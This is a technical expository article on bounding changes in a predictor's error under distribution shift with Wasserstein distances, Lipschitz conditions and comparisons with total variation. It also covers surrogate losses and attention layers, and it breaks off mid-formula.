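# Wasserstein-distance bounds on how a predictor's error changes between two data distributions

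## How are a predictor's error on a distribution and the distance between two distributions measured?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. The model's error usually changes with the data, and one branch of learning theory tries to bound that change in advance, using a measure of the distance between the two distributions. The measure treated here, the Wasserstein distance, goes back to an eighteenth-century problem about moving sand. Stating such a bound requires exact definitions of both the error and the distance.

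### Predictors, losses and domains

A predictor is a function f_θ that takes an input x and predicts its label y. The parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts, such as a neural network's weights. A loss function ℓ measures the error of a single prediction against the true label. Examples include absolute error, which is the absolute difference between the prediction and the label, and a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

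A single score tells little, so the theory averages. The expected loss, or simply the error, is the average of the loss over a whole distribution μ of input–label pairs:

E_μ(θ) = average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from μ.

The average score on a finite test set only estimates the predictor's error on the distribution. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, give each "domain" one distribution over inputs and labels, and here "domain" means that distribution. A domain therefore fixes both how common each input is and which labels go with it. The input need not determine the label, since two patients with identical test results may have different outcomes. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, therefore give each input its own distribution over labels. Much of the earlier theory assumed a fixed labelling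 function, which is the special case where each input's distribution puts all its weight on one label.

The rest of this section uses a toy example. Let the domain μ contain the inputs 0, 1 and 2, each with probability 1/3, and let the true label always equal the input. The predictor is f_θ(x) = θx with θ = 0.9, and the loss is absolute error. The three losses are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so E_μ(θ) = 0.1. Let a second domain ν contain the inputs 1, 2 and 3, with the same probabilities and labelling rule. The losses are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so E_ν(θ) = 0.2, which is double the same predictor's error on μ.

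### Covariate shift and concept shift

Any domain μ can be factored as μ(x, y) = μ(x) · μ(y | x), where μ(x) is the distribution of inputs and μ(y | x) is the distribution of labels given the input. Under covariate shift, μ(x) changes but μ(y | x) does not, as in the toy example. "Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted real prompts sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 by date, type of user and place. They fine-tuned small language models on one slice of the data and tested them on another. A separate language model then judged their answers against those of models fine-tuned on data that covered the test slice. Over 192 such pairings, the mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average. This figure doesn't measure how much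 worse their answers were, so a small but consistent gap in quality could produce it, and it is not a 73% rise in expected loss.

Under concept shift the second factor changes, so the same input now calls for a different label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two newspapers in different cities that receive the same articles. A story that one files under local news may belong under world news for the other. This change can't be detected from the inputs alone, because they are the same for both newspapers.

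Whether covariate shift or concept shift dominates seems to depend on the data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is common in computer vision, where people label pictures consistently, while concept shift is common in tabular data, where important variables are often missing. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, cite evidence that concept shift accounts for most of the lost performance across a wide range of real shifts.

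The two can also occur together, from a cause as simple as a badly calibrated sensor. Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, studied a model that predicts whether a person with type 1 diabetes will have low blood glucose (below 70 mg/dL) within the next hour. They added a constant to every sensor reading and left the true outcomes unchanged. A constant of 5 mg/dL in either direction did little harm. At +20 mg/dL, the model missed many more low-glucose events, although one standard summary of its accuracy hardly changed.

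Here both the inputs and the rule linking them to risk have changed. If a sensor runs 20 high, a reading of 75 comes from a person whose glucose is 55, so the risk associated with a reading of 75 has changed. Leung and colleagues therefore class the case as concept drift, another name for concept shift. Even a uniform displacement of the inputs need not be a pure covariate shift.

### Moving one distribution onto another

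In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to carry a pile of sand into a ditch of equal volume with the least effort. His version requires all the sand at one spot to go to a single destination, which is sometimes impossible. If the whole pile sits at 0 and the ditch has half its volume at −1 and half at 1, the pile has to split. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) recounts that Leonid Kantorovich allowed splitting in 1942. A plan that allows splitting is described by a coupling.

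A coupling of μ and ν is a joint distribution γ over pairs of points (z, z′) in which the first point on its own has distribution μ and the second has distribution ν. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, interpret it as a plan for moving mass from μ to ν, where γ(z, z′) is the amount to move from z to z′. When both distributions have finitely many points, γ is a table with a row for each starting point and a column for each destination. Each row must sum to the mass of μ at that starting point, and each column to the mass of ν at that destination. At least one coupling always exists, because the mass at each starting point can be divided among the destinations in proportion to ν.

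The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest coupling. For a number p ≥ 1,

W_p(μ, ν) = min over couplings γ of ( ∫ ‖z − z′‖^p dγ(z, z′) )^(1/p),

where ‖z − z′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. With p = 1 this is the average distance that the mass travels. With p = 2 a move of length 2 costs four times as much as a move of length 1, and the square root at the end brings the answer back to units of distance. W_p is finite as long as the average of ‖z‖^p is finite under both distributions. It also behaves as a distance should: it is zero only when μ = ν, it is the same in both directions, and the way from μ to ν is never longer than a detour through a third distribution.

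The toy example's inputs are few enough to work through by hand. A mass of 1/3 at each of 0, 1 and 2 must be moved so that 1/3 ends up at each of 1, 2 and 3. Here are three of the possible couplings.

| Coupling | Cost with p = 1 | Cost with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every mass moves one step right | 1 | 1 |
| The mass at 0 goes to 3, the others stay | 1 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Each mass splits evenly over 1, 2 and 3 | 11/9 ≈ 1.22 | √(21/9) ≈ 1.53 |

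With p = 1, three short moves and one long move have the same transport cost. With p = 2, the single long move has the highest cost of the three plans. No coupling can have a cost below 1, because the mean must rise from 1 to 2, so the mass must travel a distance of at least 1 on average, and raising p never lowers a plan's cost. The three short moves reach this bound for both values of p, so W_1 = W_2 = 1. On a line, W_1 also equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. Here they differ by 1/3 everywhere between 0 and 3, which again gives 1.

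The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If ν is μ with every point displaced by a fixed vector v, the plan that moves each point by v moves it a distance ‖v‖, and no plan can have a smaller average distance because the means differ by v. So W_p(μ, ν) = ‖v‖ for every p. *Ergodicity bounds in the Sliced Wasserstein distance for Schur stable autoregressive processes* (2025) also includes this equality as a lemma. Since a domain is a distribution over pairs, the distance between domains depends on the labels as well as the inputs. In the toy example, each pair (x, y) moves by (1, 1), so the two domains are √2 apart even though their inputs are only 1 apart.

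When a shift is not uniform, W_p depends on p. It never decreases as p grows, and it can grow a lot when a small share of the mass moves a long way. Suppose 1% of the data moves a distance of 10 and the rest stays in place. Then W_1 = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, while W_2 = √(0.01 × 100) = 1. In the limit p = ∞, the distance is the length of the longest unavoidable move, which is 10 here. Wang and colleagues argue against using W_∞ because a few outliers can make it very large even when W_1 and W_2 are small. If all the data fit in a region of diameter D, then W_2² ≤ D · W_1, which limits how far W_2 can exceed W_1. With D = 10, the two sides are equal in the example above.

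### Why not total variation?

The more familiar way to compare two distributions is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Chewi and colleagues explain that total variation is also a transport cost, where the cost per unit of probability is 1 for a move of any length and 0 for staying in place.

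Total variation ignores how far mass moves. If all of μ is at one point and all of ν is at another point 0.01 away, their total variation is 1, the maximum, and it would still be 1 if the points were much farther apart. Their Wasserstein distance is 0.01. Total variation can even be larger for a smaller shift. In the toy example, shifting the equal masses at 0, 1 and 2 by 1 gives a total variation of 1/3, because the old and new positions overlap at 1 and 2. Shifting them by only 0.01 gives a total variation of 1, because nothing overlaps. The Wasserstein distances are 1 and 0.01, so the larger shift has the larger distance, as one would want.

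Small shifts in real data tend to look like the second shift. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) tests models on Color Shifted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose target domain adds 1 to every pixel value. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this moves each image by a vector of length √784 = 28, and the Wasserstein distance is 28 for every p. Adding 0.01 to each pixel instead would give a distance of 0.28, and no reader of the digits would notice the change. Total variation would be 1 in both cases, because every original image contains pure black pixels and no shifted image does. A theorem that used total variation would therefore treat the two shifts as equally severe. Similarly, the total variation between a continuous distribution and any finite sample from it is always 1, while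 the Wasserstein distance shrinks as the sample grows.

Total variation can also stay large while W_1 shrinks when a distribution changes only at a fine scale, without shifting as a whole. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of the density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1, which is a uniform density with n ripples. As n grows, the ripples get narrower but keep the same height. The total variation distance from the uniform density is 1/π, about 0.32, for every n. W_1 is 1/(2πn), or about 0.0016 for a hundred ripples, because the excess mass on each crest only has to move to the trough beside it.

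W_1 is not always preferable to total variation, because it is more sensitive to rare, extreme outliers. If one part in a thousand of the data moves a distance of 10,000, total variation is 0.001 and W_1 is 10. On a region of diameter D, W_1 is at most D times the total variation, as Panaretos and Zemel note. For continuous data, total variation has no comparable bound in terms of W_1.

### How fast a function can change

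Knowing that the data moved by 0.01 is of no use if the loss can leap over such a distance. The last definition measures how quickly a function responds to its argument. The Lipschitz constant L of a function g is the largest value of

|g(z) − g(z′)| / ‖z − z′‖

over all pairs of distinct points, or the number that these ratios approach if none of them attains it. The function g(x) = 3x − 1 has L = 3, since a step of 0.01 in x always changes the output by 0.03. For g(x) = x² the ratio works out as x + x′. On the interval from 0 to 2 that sum comes as close to 4 as one likes, so L = 4; on the whole line it grows without limit and no finite constant exists. A function with a jump has none either. With several inputs the steepest direction decides: g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has L = 5, reached by moving along the direction (3, 4). In the toy example the loss at input x is 0.1x, and its Lipschitz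 constant is 0.1.

Suppose a predictor with fixed parameters θ has a known error E_μ(θ) on a domain μ, and a second domain ν is a known Wasserstein distance from μ. How far can E_ν(θ) be from E_μ(θ), and what must we know about the predictor and the loss to bound the difference?

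## Why does a small Wasserstein distance limit how much a fixed predictor's error can change?

A coupling pairs points of μ with points of ν. If the paired points lie close together and the loss cannot change much over a short distance, then the two points in each pair have nearly the same loss. The average losses under μ and ν are therefore nearly equal, and the theorem bounds their difference with explicit constants.

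Wang and colleagues prove it as the first lemma of their paper on gradual domain adaptation, which means adapting a model through a chain of intermediate domains. They assume that the predictor is R-Lipschitz, so that |f_θ(x) − f_θ(x′)| ≤ R‖x − x′‖ for all inputs. They also assume that the loss is L-Lipschitz in the prediction and in the label separately: moving either one by a unit changes the loss by at most L. Absolute error has L = 1. A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 when the answer becomes wrong has no finite L, so the lemma does not cover it. Under these two assumptions, for every p ≥ 1,

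|E_μ(θ) − E_ν(θ)| ≤ L √(R² + 1) · W_p(μ, ν).

The parameters θ are the same on both sides, and it doesn't matter how they were chosen. The domains may differ in their inputs, their labels or both.

### The proof

Take any coupling γ of μ and ν. Write (x, y) for a point from μ and (x′, y′) for its partner from ν.

1. The first point on its own has distribution μ and the second has distribution ν, so the difference between the two errors is a single average over pairs: E_μ(θ) − E_ν(θ) = ∫ [ℓ(f_θ(x), y) − ℓ(f_θ(x′), y′)] dγ.
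2. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. So |E_μ(θ) − E_ν(θ)| ≤ ∫ |ℓ(f_θ(x), y) − ℓ(f_θ(x′), y′)| dγ.
3. Change the prediction first and the label second. By the triangle inequality and the condition on the loss, the quantity inside the integral is at most L|f_θ(x) − f_θ(x′)| + L|y − y′|.
4. By the condition on the predictor, that is at most LR‖x − x′‖ + L|y − y′|.
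5. For any numbers a and b, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Ra + b ≤ √(R² + 1) · √(a² + b²). Put a = ‖x − x′‖ and b = |y − y′|. Then √(a² + b²) is the straight-line distance between the two pairs, and the error difference is at most L√(R² + 1) times the average distance that γ moves the mass.
6. Steps 1 to 5 work for every coupling, so they work for the cheapest one, whose average distance is W_1(μ, ν).
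7. Raising p never lowers a plan's cost, so W_1 ≤ W_p, and the bound holds for every p.

The last step only loosens the bound. In the earlier case where 1% of the data moves a distance of 10, the W_2 bound is ten times as large as the W_1 bound. Wang and colleagues count the free choice of p as an advantage over an earlier analysis by Kumar, Ma and Liang, which covered only p = ∞, but p = 1 always gives the tightest bound.

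### The constant

At step 5, the published proof by Wang and colleagues instead bounds Ra + b by √(R² + 1) · (a + b), then equates the least average of a + b with W_1. This is correct if the distance between two pairs is the input distance plus the label distance, and their definition of W_p leaves the choice of distance open. But with that distance the constant is larger than necessary, because Ra + b ≤ max(R, 1) · (a + b). Using max(R, 1) reduces the constant most at R = 1, from 1.41 to 1. At R = 10, it reduces the constant only from 10.05 to 10.

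If the distance is instead the straight-line distance, the published chain of inequalities has a gap, because a + b can be up to √2 times that distance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality fills the gap, so the lemma is true as stated. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeats the original steps and constant.

Both constants can give a looser bound than step 4, which weights input moves by R and label moves by 1. When a coupling changes no labels, step 4 gives LR times the distance between the inputs. The constant √(R² + 1) is always larger than R, so it loosens the bound to allow for label changes that don't occur. The constant max(R, 1) does so only when R is below 1.

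### A worked example

Suppose the first domain's inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and the second domain's follow N(1, 1). The label is always 0, the predictor is f_θ(x) = 0.5x and the loss is absolute error. The loss at x is therefore 0.5|x|, with R = 0.5 and L = 1. An optimal transport plan moves every point by 1 and changes no labels, so W_p = 1 for every p.

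The average of |x| is 0.798 under N(0, 1) and 1.167 under N(1, 1). The error is half this average, so it rises from 0.399 to 0.583, a change of 0.184. The table shows the steps of the proof for the coupling that moves every input one unit to the right.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual change in error | 0.184 |
| After step 2 (absolute changes) | 0.413 |
| After step 4 (Lipschitz conditions) | 0.500 |
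| Summed distance, constant max(R, 1) | 1.000 |
| Published constant √(R² + 1) | 1.118 |

Before the constants enter, step 2 loosens the bound by the largest proportion. Half of the inputs start to the right of 0, and their loss rises by the full 0.5. Another 16% start to the left of −1, and their loss falls by 0.5 because they move towards 0. The rises and falls partly cancel in the real average, but step 2 counts them all as rises.

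This matters most when the shift is small. If the mean moves by 0.1, the error changes by 0.002 while step 4 gives 0.05, 25 times too large. The loss is lowest at 0, where the first domain is centred, so for small shifts the increases and decreases in the loss almost cancel, and the true change grows with the square of the shift. If the mean moves by 10, nearly every input ends up far to the right of 0, and the error changes by 4.60 while step 4 gives 5.

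### Can a better theorem close the gap?

Steps 1, 2 and 6 use nothing about predictors. They show that for any function g with Lipschitz constant 1, the averages of g under μ and ν differ by at most W_1(μ, ν). The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem adds that this limit is attained:

W_1(μ, ν) = max over 1-Lipschitz functions g of (average of g under μ − average of g under ν).

This equality is called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. Suppose a haulier offers to buy sand at every spot in the pile and sell it back at every spot in the ditch, and promises that the prices at any two spots differ by no more than the distance between them. Using the haulier then never costs more than moving the sand oneself. By the theorem, some set of prices earns the haulier exactly the cost of the cheapest coupling. When the distributions have finitely many points, this is a case of linear programming duality, which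 Chewi and colleagues say Kantorovich introduced through the transport problem.

Duality also gives a way to check a distance by hand. *Functional Analysis* (2021) explains that any coupling gives an upper bound on W_1 and any 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound, so if the two bounds are equal, the coupling is optimal. For the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3, the coupling that moves each input up by 1 gives an upper bound of 1. The function g(x) = x has averages 1 and 2 on the two sets, which gives a lower bound of 1. So W_1 = 1, and we don't need to check other couplings.

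Let L_g be the Lipschitz constant of the loss g(x, y) = ℓ(f_θ(x), y) as a function of input and label together. The lemma's L√(R² + 1) is an upper bound on L_g. Scaling the duality formula by L_g shows that, among all functions with this Lipschitz constant, the largest difference between the averages under μ and ν is L_g · W_1(μ, ν). So no theorem that uses only L_g and W_1 can give a smaller bound.

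A loss cannot be negative, but the maximizing function might be. *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) notes that adding a constant to an optimal function leaves it optimal. If the data fit in a bounded region, a Lipschitz function is bounded there, so a large enough constant makes it nonnegative. For unbounded data, *A Differential Equation Approach for Wasserstein GANs and Beyond* (2024) states that a maximizing function generally exists when both distributions have a finite average distance from the origin. That function may have no lower bound, but one can replace all its values below some very low level with that level, then add a constant. If the level is low enough, this changes the difference between the function's averages under the two distributions by as little as one likes.

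The Gaussian example shows the same thing with ordinary predictors. If we replace f_θ(x) = 0.5x with 0.5x + 5 and keep everything else, R, L and W_1 don't change. But almost every prediction is now positive, so moving inputs to the right raises nearly every loss. The error rises from 5 to 5.5, and this change matches the 0.5 from step 4 to more than twenty decimal places. The original predictor's error changes by 0.184, but the bound is the same for both predictors.

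The bound with the published constant, √(R² + 1), can also be reached. If f_θ(x) = 0.5x as before, with all of μ at the pair (0, 0) and all of ν at (0.5, −1), the distance between μ and ν is √1.25 ≈ 1.118. The constant is also √1.25, because R = 0.5. The prediction moves to 0.25 while the label moves to −1, so the error rises from 0 to 1.25, which equals the constant times the distance. With straight-line distance, then, no smaller constant that depends only on R can replace √(R² + 1).

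In this worst case the label falls as the input rises, and the loss |0.5x − y| increases fastest in that direction. Many shifts move the data in other directions. In the toy example with predictor 0.9x, each pair moves along (1, 1), so the label rises with the input. There R = 0.9 and the distance is √2, so the lemma bounds the change in error by 1.90, while the actual change is 0.1. The loss rises by only 0.07 per unit of distance along (1, 1), compared with 1.35 in its steepest direction. A sharper bound must therefore use more information, such as the slope of this predictor's loss in the direction the data move.

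### Other distances, other classes of function

By duality, W_1 is the largest difference in expected value between the two distributions, over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Other classes of functions give other distances, each with its own bound on how much the error can change.

An earlier result of the same kind uses functions from a kernel space. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two inputs that equals the inner product of their feature vectors φ(x) and φ(x′), and the functions in its space are those that one can write as an inner product of φ(x) with a fixed vector. Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, measure the distance between inputs as ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖. They assume that the loss, seen as a function of the input, belongs to the kernel space and has norm at most 1. The norm is the length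 of the fixed vector, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of this distance. In the notation used here, their first lemma is

E_ν(θ) ≤ E_μ(θ) + W_1(μ, ν).

The bound has no constant in front of W_1 because the norm is set to 1; with a norm of M, the constant would be M. Their proof first bounds the change in error by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the two domains' average feature vectors. It then uses a coupling to bound that discrepancy by the transport cost. Since the discrepancy is never larger than the transport cost, this last step can also loosen the bound.

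Redko and colleagues transport only the inputs, and measure the error of one function of the input against another. To bound the error on real labels, they have to add a term for how well any single predictor can do on both domains. The 2022 lemma transports inputs and labels together, which removes that term. It also replaces the kernel-space norm with R and L. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) places the Wasserstein bounds of 2017 and 2018 in a longer line of results that began with bounds based on total variation and related distances.

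The total variation bound belongs to the class of bounded functions. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, give the formula: total variation is half the largest difference in averages over all functions with values between −1 and 1. For a loss with values between 0 and M, this becomes

|E_μ(θ) − E_ν(θ)| ≤ M · TV(μ, ν).

The error changes by at most M times the total variation distance TV, because the best coupling leaves all but a fraction TV of the mass in place, and moving a point changes its loss by at most M. The argument doesn't require a Lipschitz loss, so it also covers a loss that jumps from 0 to 1.

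The Wasserstein bound L_g · W_1 is smaller than M · TV exactly when W_1/TV is smaller than M/L_g. The ratio M/L_g is the distance over which the loss would cover its whole range if it rose at its steepest rate throughout. When the loss in the Gaussian example is capped at 1, M = 1 and L_g = 0.5, so this distance is 2.

| Inputs (mean, standard deviation) | Actual change | 0.5 · W_1 | 1 · TV |
|---|---|---|---|
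| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | 0.151 | 0.500 | 0.383 |
| (0, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.1) | 0.110 | 0.150 | 0.866 |

The wide distributions overlap so much that total variation gives the better bound. The narrow ones hardly overlap but are close together, so the Wasserstein bound is nearly six times smaller than the total variation bound.

The Wasserstein bound can be looser than the total variation bound when the loss is steep. Redko and colleagues argue that Wasserstein bounds are tighter in general, because W_1 ≤ D · TV on a region of diameter D. But this only gives L_g · W_1 ≤ L_g · D · TV, and L_g · D is never less than M, since a loss with constant L_g cannot vary by more than L_g · D across the region. For example, suppose the loss on the interval from 0 to 1 is 10x, capped at 1. Suppose also that μ has all its mass at 0, while ν has 90% at 0 and 10% at 1. The error rises from 0 to 0.1, and the total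 variation bound is exactly 0.1. W_1 is also 0.1, but L_g = 10, so the Wasserstein bound is 1, the highest value the loss can take.

The total variation and Wasserstein bounds can be combined, because moving a pair from z to z′ changes its loss by at most the smaller of L_g‖z − z′‖ and M. The smallest expected value of this minimum over all couplings of μ and ν gives a bound at least as tight as either one. Suppose L_g = M = 1 and all of μ is at 0, while ν has 99% of its mass at 0.01 and 1% at 10. Total variation gives a bound of 1 and W_1 gives about 0.11. The combined bound is about 0.02, because each outlier counts for M and every other point counts only for the distance it moved.

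## What must be true of the predictor and the loss for the bound to hold?

The lemma of Wang and colleagues requires finite constants R for the predictor and L for the loss. The share of wrong answers, the most familiar score for a classifier, has no finite L, and the attention layers in modern language models have no finite R. One can still bound the change in error in both cases, but the modified bounds cover fewer shifts, grow faster with the distance, or come with some loss of accuracy.

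### Wrong answers can appear all at once

Suppose a classifier labels inputs of 0 or more "positive" and the rest "negative", and the true label is always "negative". If all of μ is at −0.001 and all of ν is at 0.001, the classifier's 0–1 error (its share of wrong labels) rises from 0 on μ to 1 on ν, while W_p is 0.002 for every p. Moving both points closer to 0 makes W_p arbitrarily small, but the error still rises by 1, so no constant times W_p can bound the rise. The labelling rule is the same in both domains, so this is a pure covariate shift.

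Every classifier that can give more than one answer jumps like this at its decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different answers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a classifier Lipschitz when its scores are Lipschitz. The model computes a score for each class and answers with the highest-scoring class.

The jump does harm only if data lie near the boundary. Consider couplings that keep each point's label, and let W_1 be the least average distance that such a coupling moves the inputs. Pick any distance t. A right answer can become wrong only if the point starts within t of the boundary or moves farther than t. The average move is W_1, so at most a share W_1/t of the points can move farther than t. For every t > 0, then,

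rise in 0–1 error ≤ (share of μ within t of the boundary) + W_1/t.

Suppose the inputs follow N(0, 1), the boundary is at 0 and the classifier is always right on μ. The share of μ within t of 0 is at most 0.8t. If W_1 = 0.01, the best choice of t is about 0.11, and the bound is 0.18. The worst real case is not far below this. Moving the 13% of points nearest to 0 just across the boundary makes all of them wrong, and the average distance moved, over all points, is 0.01. The bound shrinks with the square root of W_1, so if W_1 is a hundred times smaller, the bound is only ten times smaller.

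### Margins and the ramp loss

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the 0–1 error with the ramp loss, which is continuous. Their labels are −1 and 1, and their model computes a linear score w·x + b, where w has length at most R. The margin m is the label times the score, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The ramp loss is 1 when m is 0 or less, falls linearly to 0 at m = 1, and stays at 0 for larger m.

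The ramp loss changes by at most R per unit of movement in the input, so the lemma covers it. It is also never smaller than the 0–1 loss. If the coupling keeps labels, then

0–1 error on ν ≤ (ramp loss on μ) + R · W_1.

Kumar, Ma and Liang prove another bound, which uses the longest move instead of the average one. Suppose that each class can move from μ to ν without any point travelling farther than d, and that Rd is less than 1. A point can be wrong after such a move only if its margin was at most Rd before. Its ramp loss was then at least 1 − Rd. The average ramp loss on μ limits how many such points there can be, so

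0–1 error on ν ≤ (ramp loss on μ) / (1 − Rd).

The published statement has an extra factor of 2, which the proof doesn't need. If the ramp loss on μ is 0.02 and every point moves a distance d with Rd = 0.5, the ratio bound is 0.04, while the first bound is 0.52. When all points move equally far, the ratio bound is smaller whenever the first bound is below 1. But the ratio gives no bound if even one outlier moves by 1/R or more. In the earlier case where 1% of the data moves a distance of 10, the first bound adds only 0.1 when R = 1.

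When the ramp loss on μ is 0, every point lies at least 1/R from the boundary on the correct side, so a shift that moves every point less than 1/R can't cause an error. Kumar, Ma and Liang give an example in which a second shift of the same size makes every prediction wrong. Half of the data sits at (1, 1) with label 1 and half at (−1, −1) with label −1, and the classifier's score is the second coordinate. The first shift moves the second coordinates to 1/3 and −1/3, and the second moves them to −1/3 and 1/3, so every point moves 2/3 each time. After the first shift, the 0–1 error is still 0, but the ramp loss has risen from 0 to 2/3, which shows that the points are now closer to the boundary. After the second, the 0–1 error is 1.

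For classifiers with more than two classes and nonlinear scores, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. Brau and colleagues show that if the vector of scores is R-Lipschitz, moving an input by less than the margin divided by R√2 cannot change the predicted class. This radius can replace the distance to the boundary in the bound with t above. It guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same, whether or not it is correct.

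### Which losses qualify

Training rarely minimizes the 0–1 error, because that error is flat between jumps and so has no slope to guide changes to the parameters. Training instead minimizes a surrogate, a loss that changes gradually and is high when answers are wrong. The lemma requires the surrogate to have a finite Lipschitz constant in both the prediction and the label. In the table, "none" means no finite constant exists, and the two-class losses use labels −1 and 1.

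| Loss | Constant in the prediction | Constant in the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss | none | 1/2 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp loss | 1 | 1/2 |
| Hinge loss (ramp loss without the cap at 1) | 1 | none, unless scores are bounded |
| Cross-entropy of the logits | √2 | none, unless logits are bounded |
| Cross-entropy of the probabilities | none, unless they stay above a floor | none, unless they stay above a floor |
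| Squared error | none, unless errors are bounded | none, unless errors are bounded |

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers with many classes, including language models. The model computes scores called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Its gradient in the logits is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient's length is at most √2, and it approaches √2 when the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses this bound to derive the loss's Lipschitz constant, √2. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extends the result to other ways of measuring distance between logits. For example, the constant is 2 if the distance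 is the largest change in any single logit.

Cross-entropy has no finite Lipschitz constant as a function of the probabilities, because the slope of −ln p is 1/p in size, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. *Towards Understanding Multi-Round Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gets a finite constant by assuming a floor under p. A floor of 0.01 gives a constant of 100. When p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, it changes by less than 0.01, but the loss rises by 4.6. In a two-class model, the gap between the logits also changes by about 4.6, so the loss rises gradually as a function of the logits. To apply the lemma to cross-entropy, it is therefore better to take f_θ(x) to be the logits.

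Label changes cause a separate problem. If the true class changes from i to j while the logits stay the same, cross-entropy changes by the gap between logits i and j, which has no upper limit and can be very large for confident models. The hinge loss can also change by an unlimited amount when the label changes. *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) assumes that scores never exceed M in absolute value, so a changed label alters the hinge loss by at most 2M. A coupling that keeps labels avoids the problem, but one exists only if each class has the same probability in both domains.

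The squared error (f_θ(x) − y)² has Lipschitz constant 2M with respect to the error f_θ(x) − y if errors never exceed M in absolute value, as with x² earlier. If errors can be arbitrarily large, a small W_1 does not limit how much the expected loss can change. For example, let f_θ(x) = x, let every label be 0, and let μ have all its mass at 0. Moving one millionth of the mass to 10,000 gives a W_1 of only 0.01 but raises the expected loss from 0 to 100.

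Wang and colleagues assume that all inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, which they consider a mild condition because preprocessing can ensure it. If the labels are also bounded, this assumption bounds the errors of a Lipschitz predictor. Rescaling the inputs doesn't tighten the bound, though, because dividing every input by 100 makes the distances between inputs 100 times smaller but the predictor 100 times steeper.

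A bound on a surrogate loss also gives a bound on the 0–1 error. When a classifier is wrong, it gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2. The 0–1 error is therefore at most the cross-entropy divided by ln 2. Suppose the cross-entropy on μ is 0.1, the logits have R = 1, and the inputs move by W_1 = 0.1 with their labels unchanged. The cross-entropy on ν is then at most 0.1 + 0.1√2 ≈ 0.24, and the 0–1 error is at most 35%. This upper limit on the new error can be far above the old error even when the shift is tiny, so it doesn't bound the change in accuracy in the way that the lemma bounds the change in the loss.

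### Predictors without a finite constant

A network built from matrix multiplications and common activation functions has a finite Lipschitz constant, because each layer has one and the product of these constants is an upper bound on the network's. This bound can differ greatly between equally accurate networks. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two small networks to about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They limited one network's weights during training, which kept its bound at 15.2. The other network, trained by a standard method, had a bound of 7,619.

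Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and replaces each vector with a weighted average of all of them. The weights come from a softmax of the dot products between vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the output can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. In the simplest case, each token is a single number, and the weights for token i are the softmax of x_i · x_j over all j. When x_i = 0, all the products are 0, so all the weights are equal. Output i then changes with x_i at a rate equal to the variance of the tokens plus one over their number, and this rate has no upper limit because the variance can be arbitrarily large.

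For example, let the tokens be 0, 100 and −100, so that the output for the first token is 0. If the first token moves to 0.01, its products with the other two are 1 and −1, and its output jumps to about 57.5, more than 5,000 times the size of the move. If the other two tokens were ten times larger, a move one tenth the size would change the output ten times as much.

The proof of the lemma compares losses only at points of μ and points of ν, so it is enough for the predictor to be Lipschitz on a region that contains both. Kim and colleagues note that attention is Lipschitz on any closed, bounded region. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give an explicit constant. If no token vector is longer than B and the sequence has n tokens, the constant is at most

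√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² B⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

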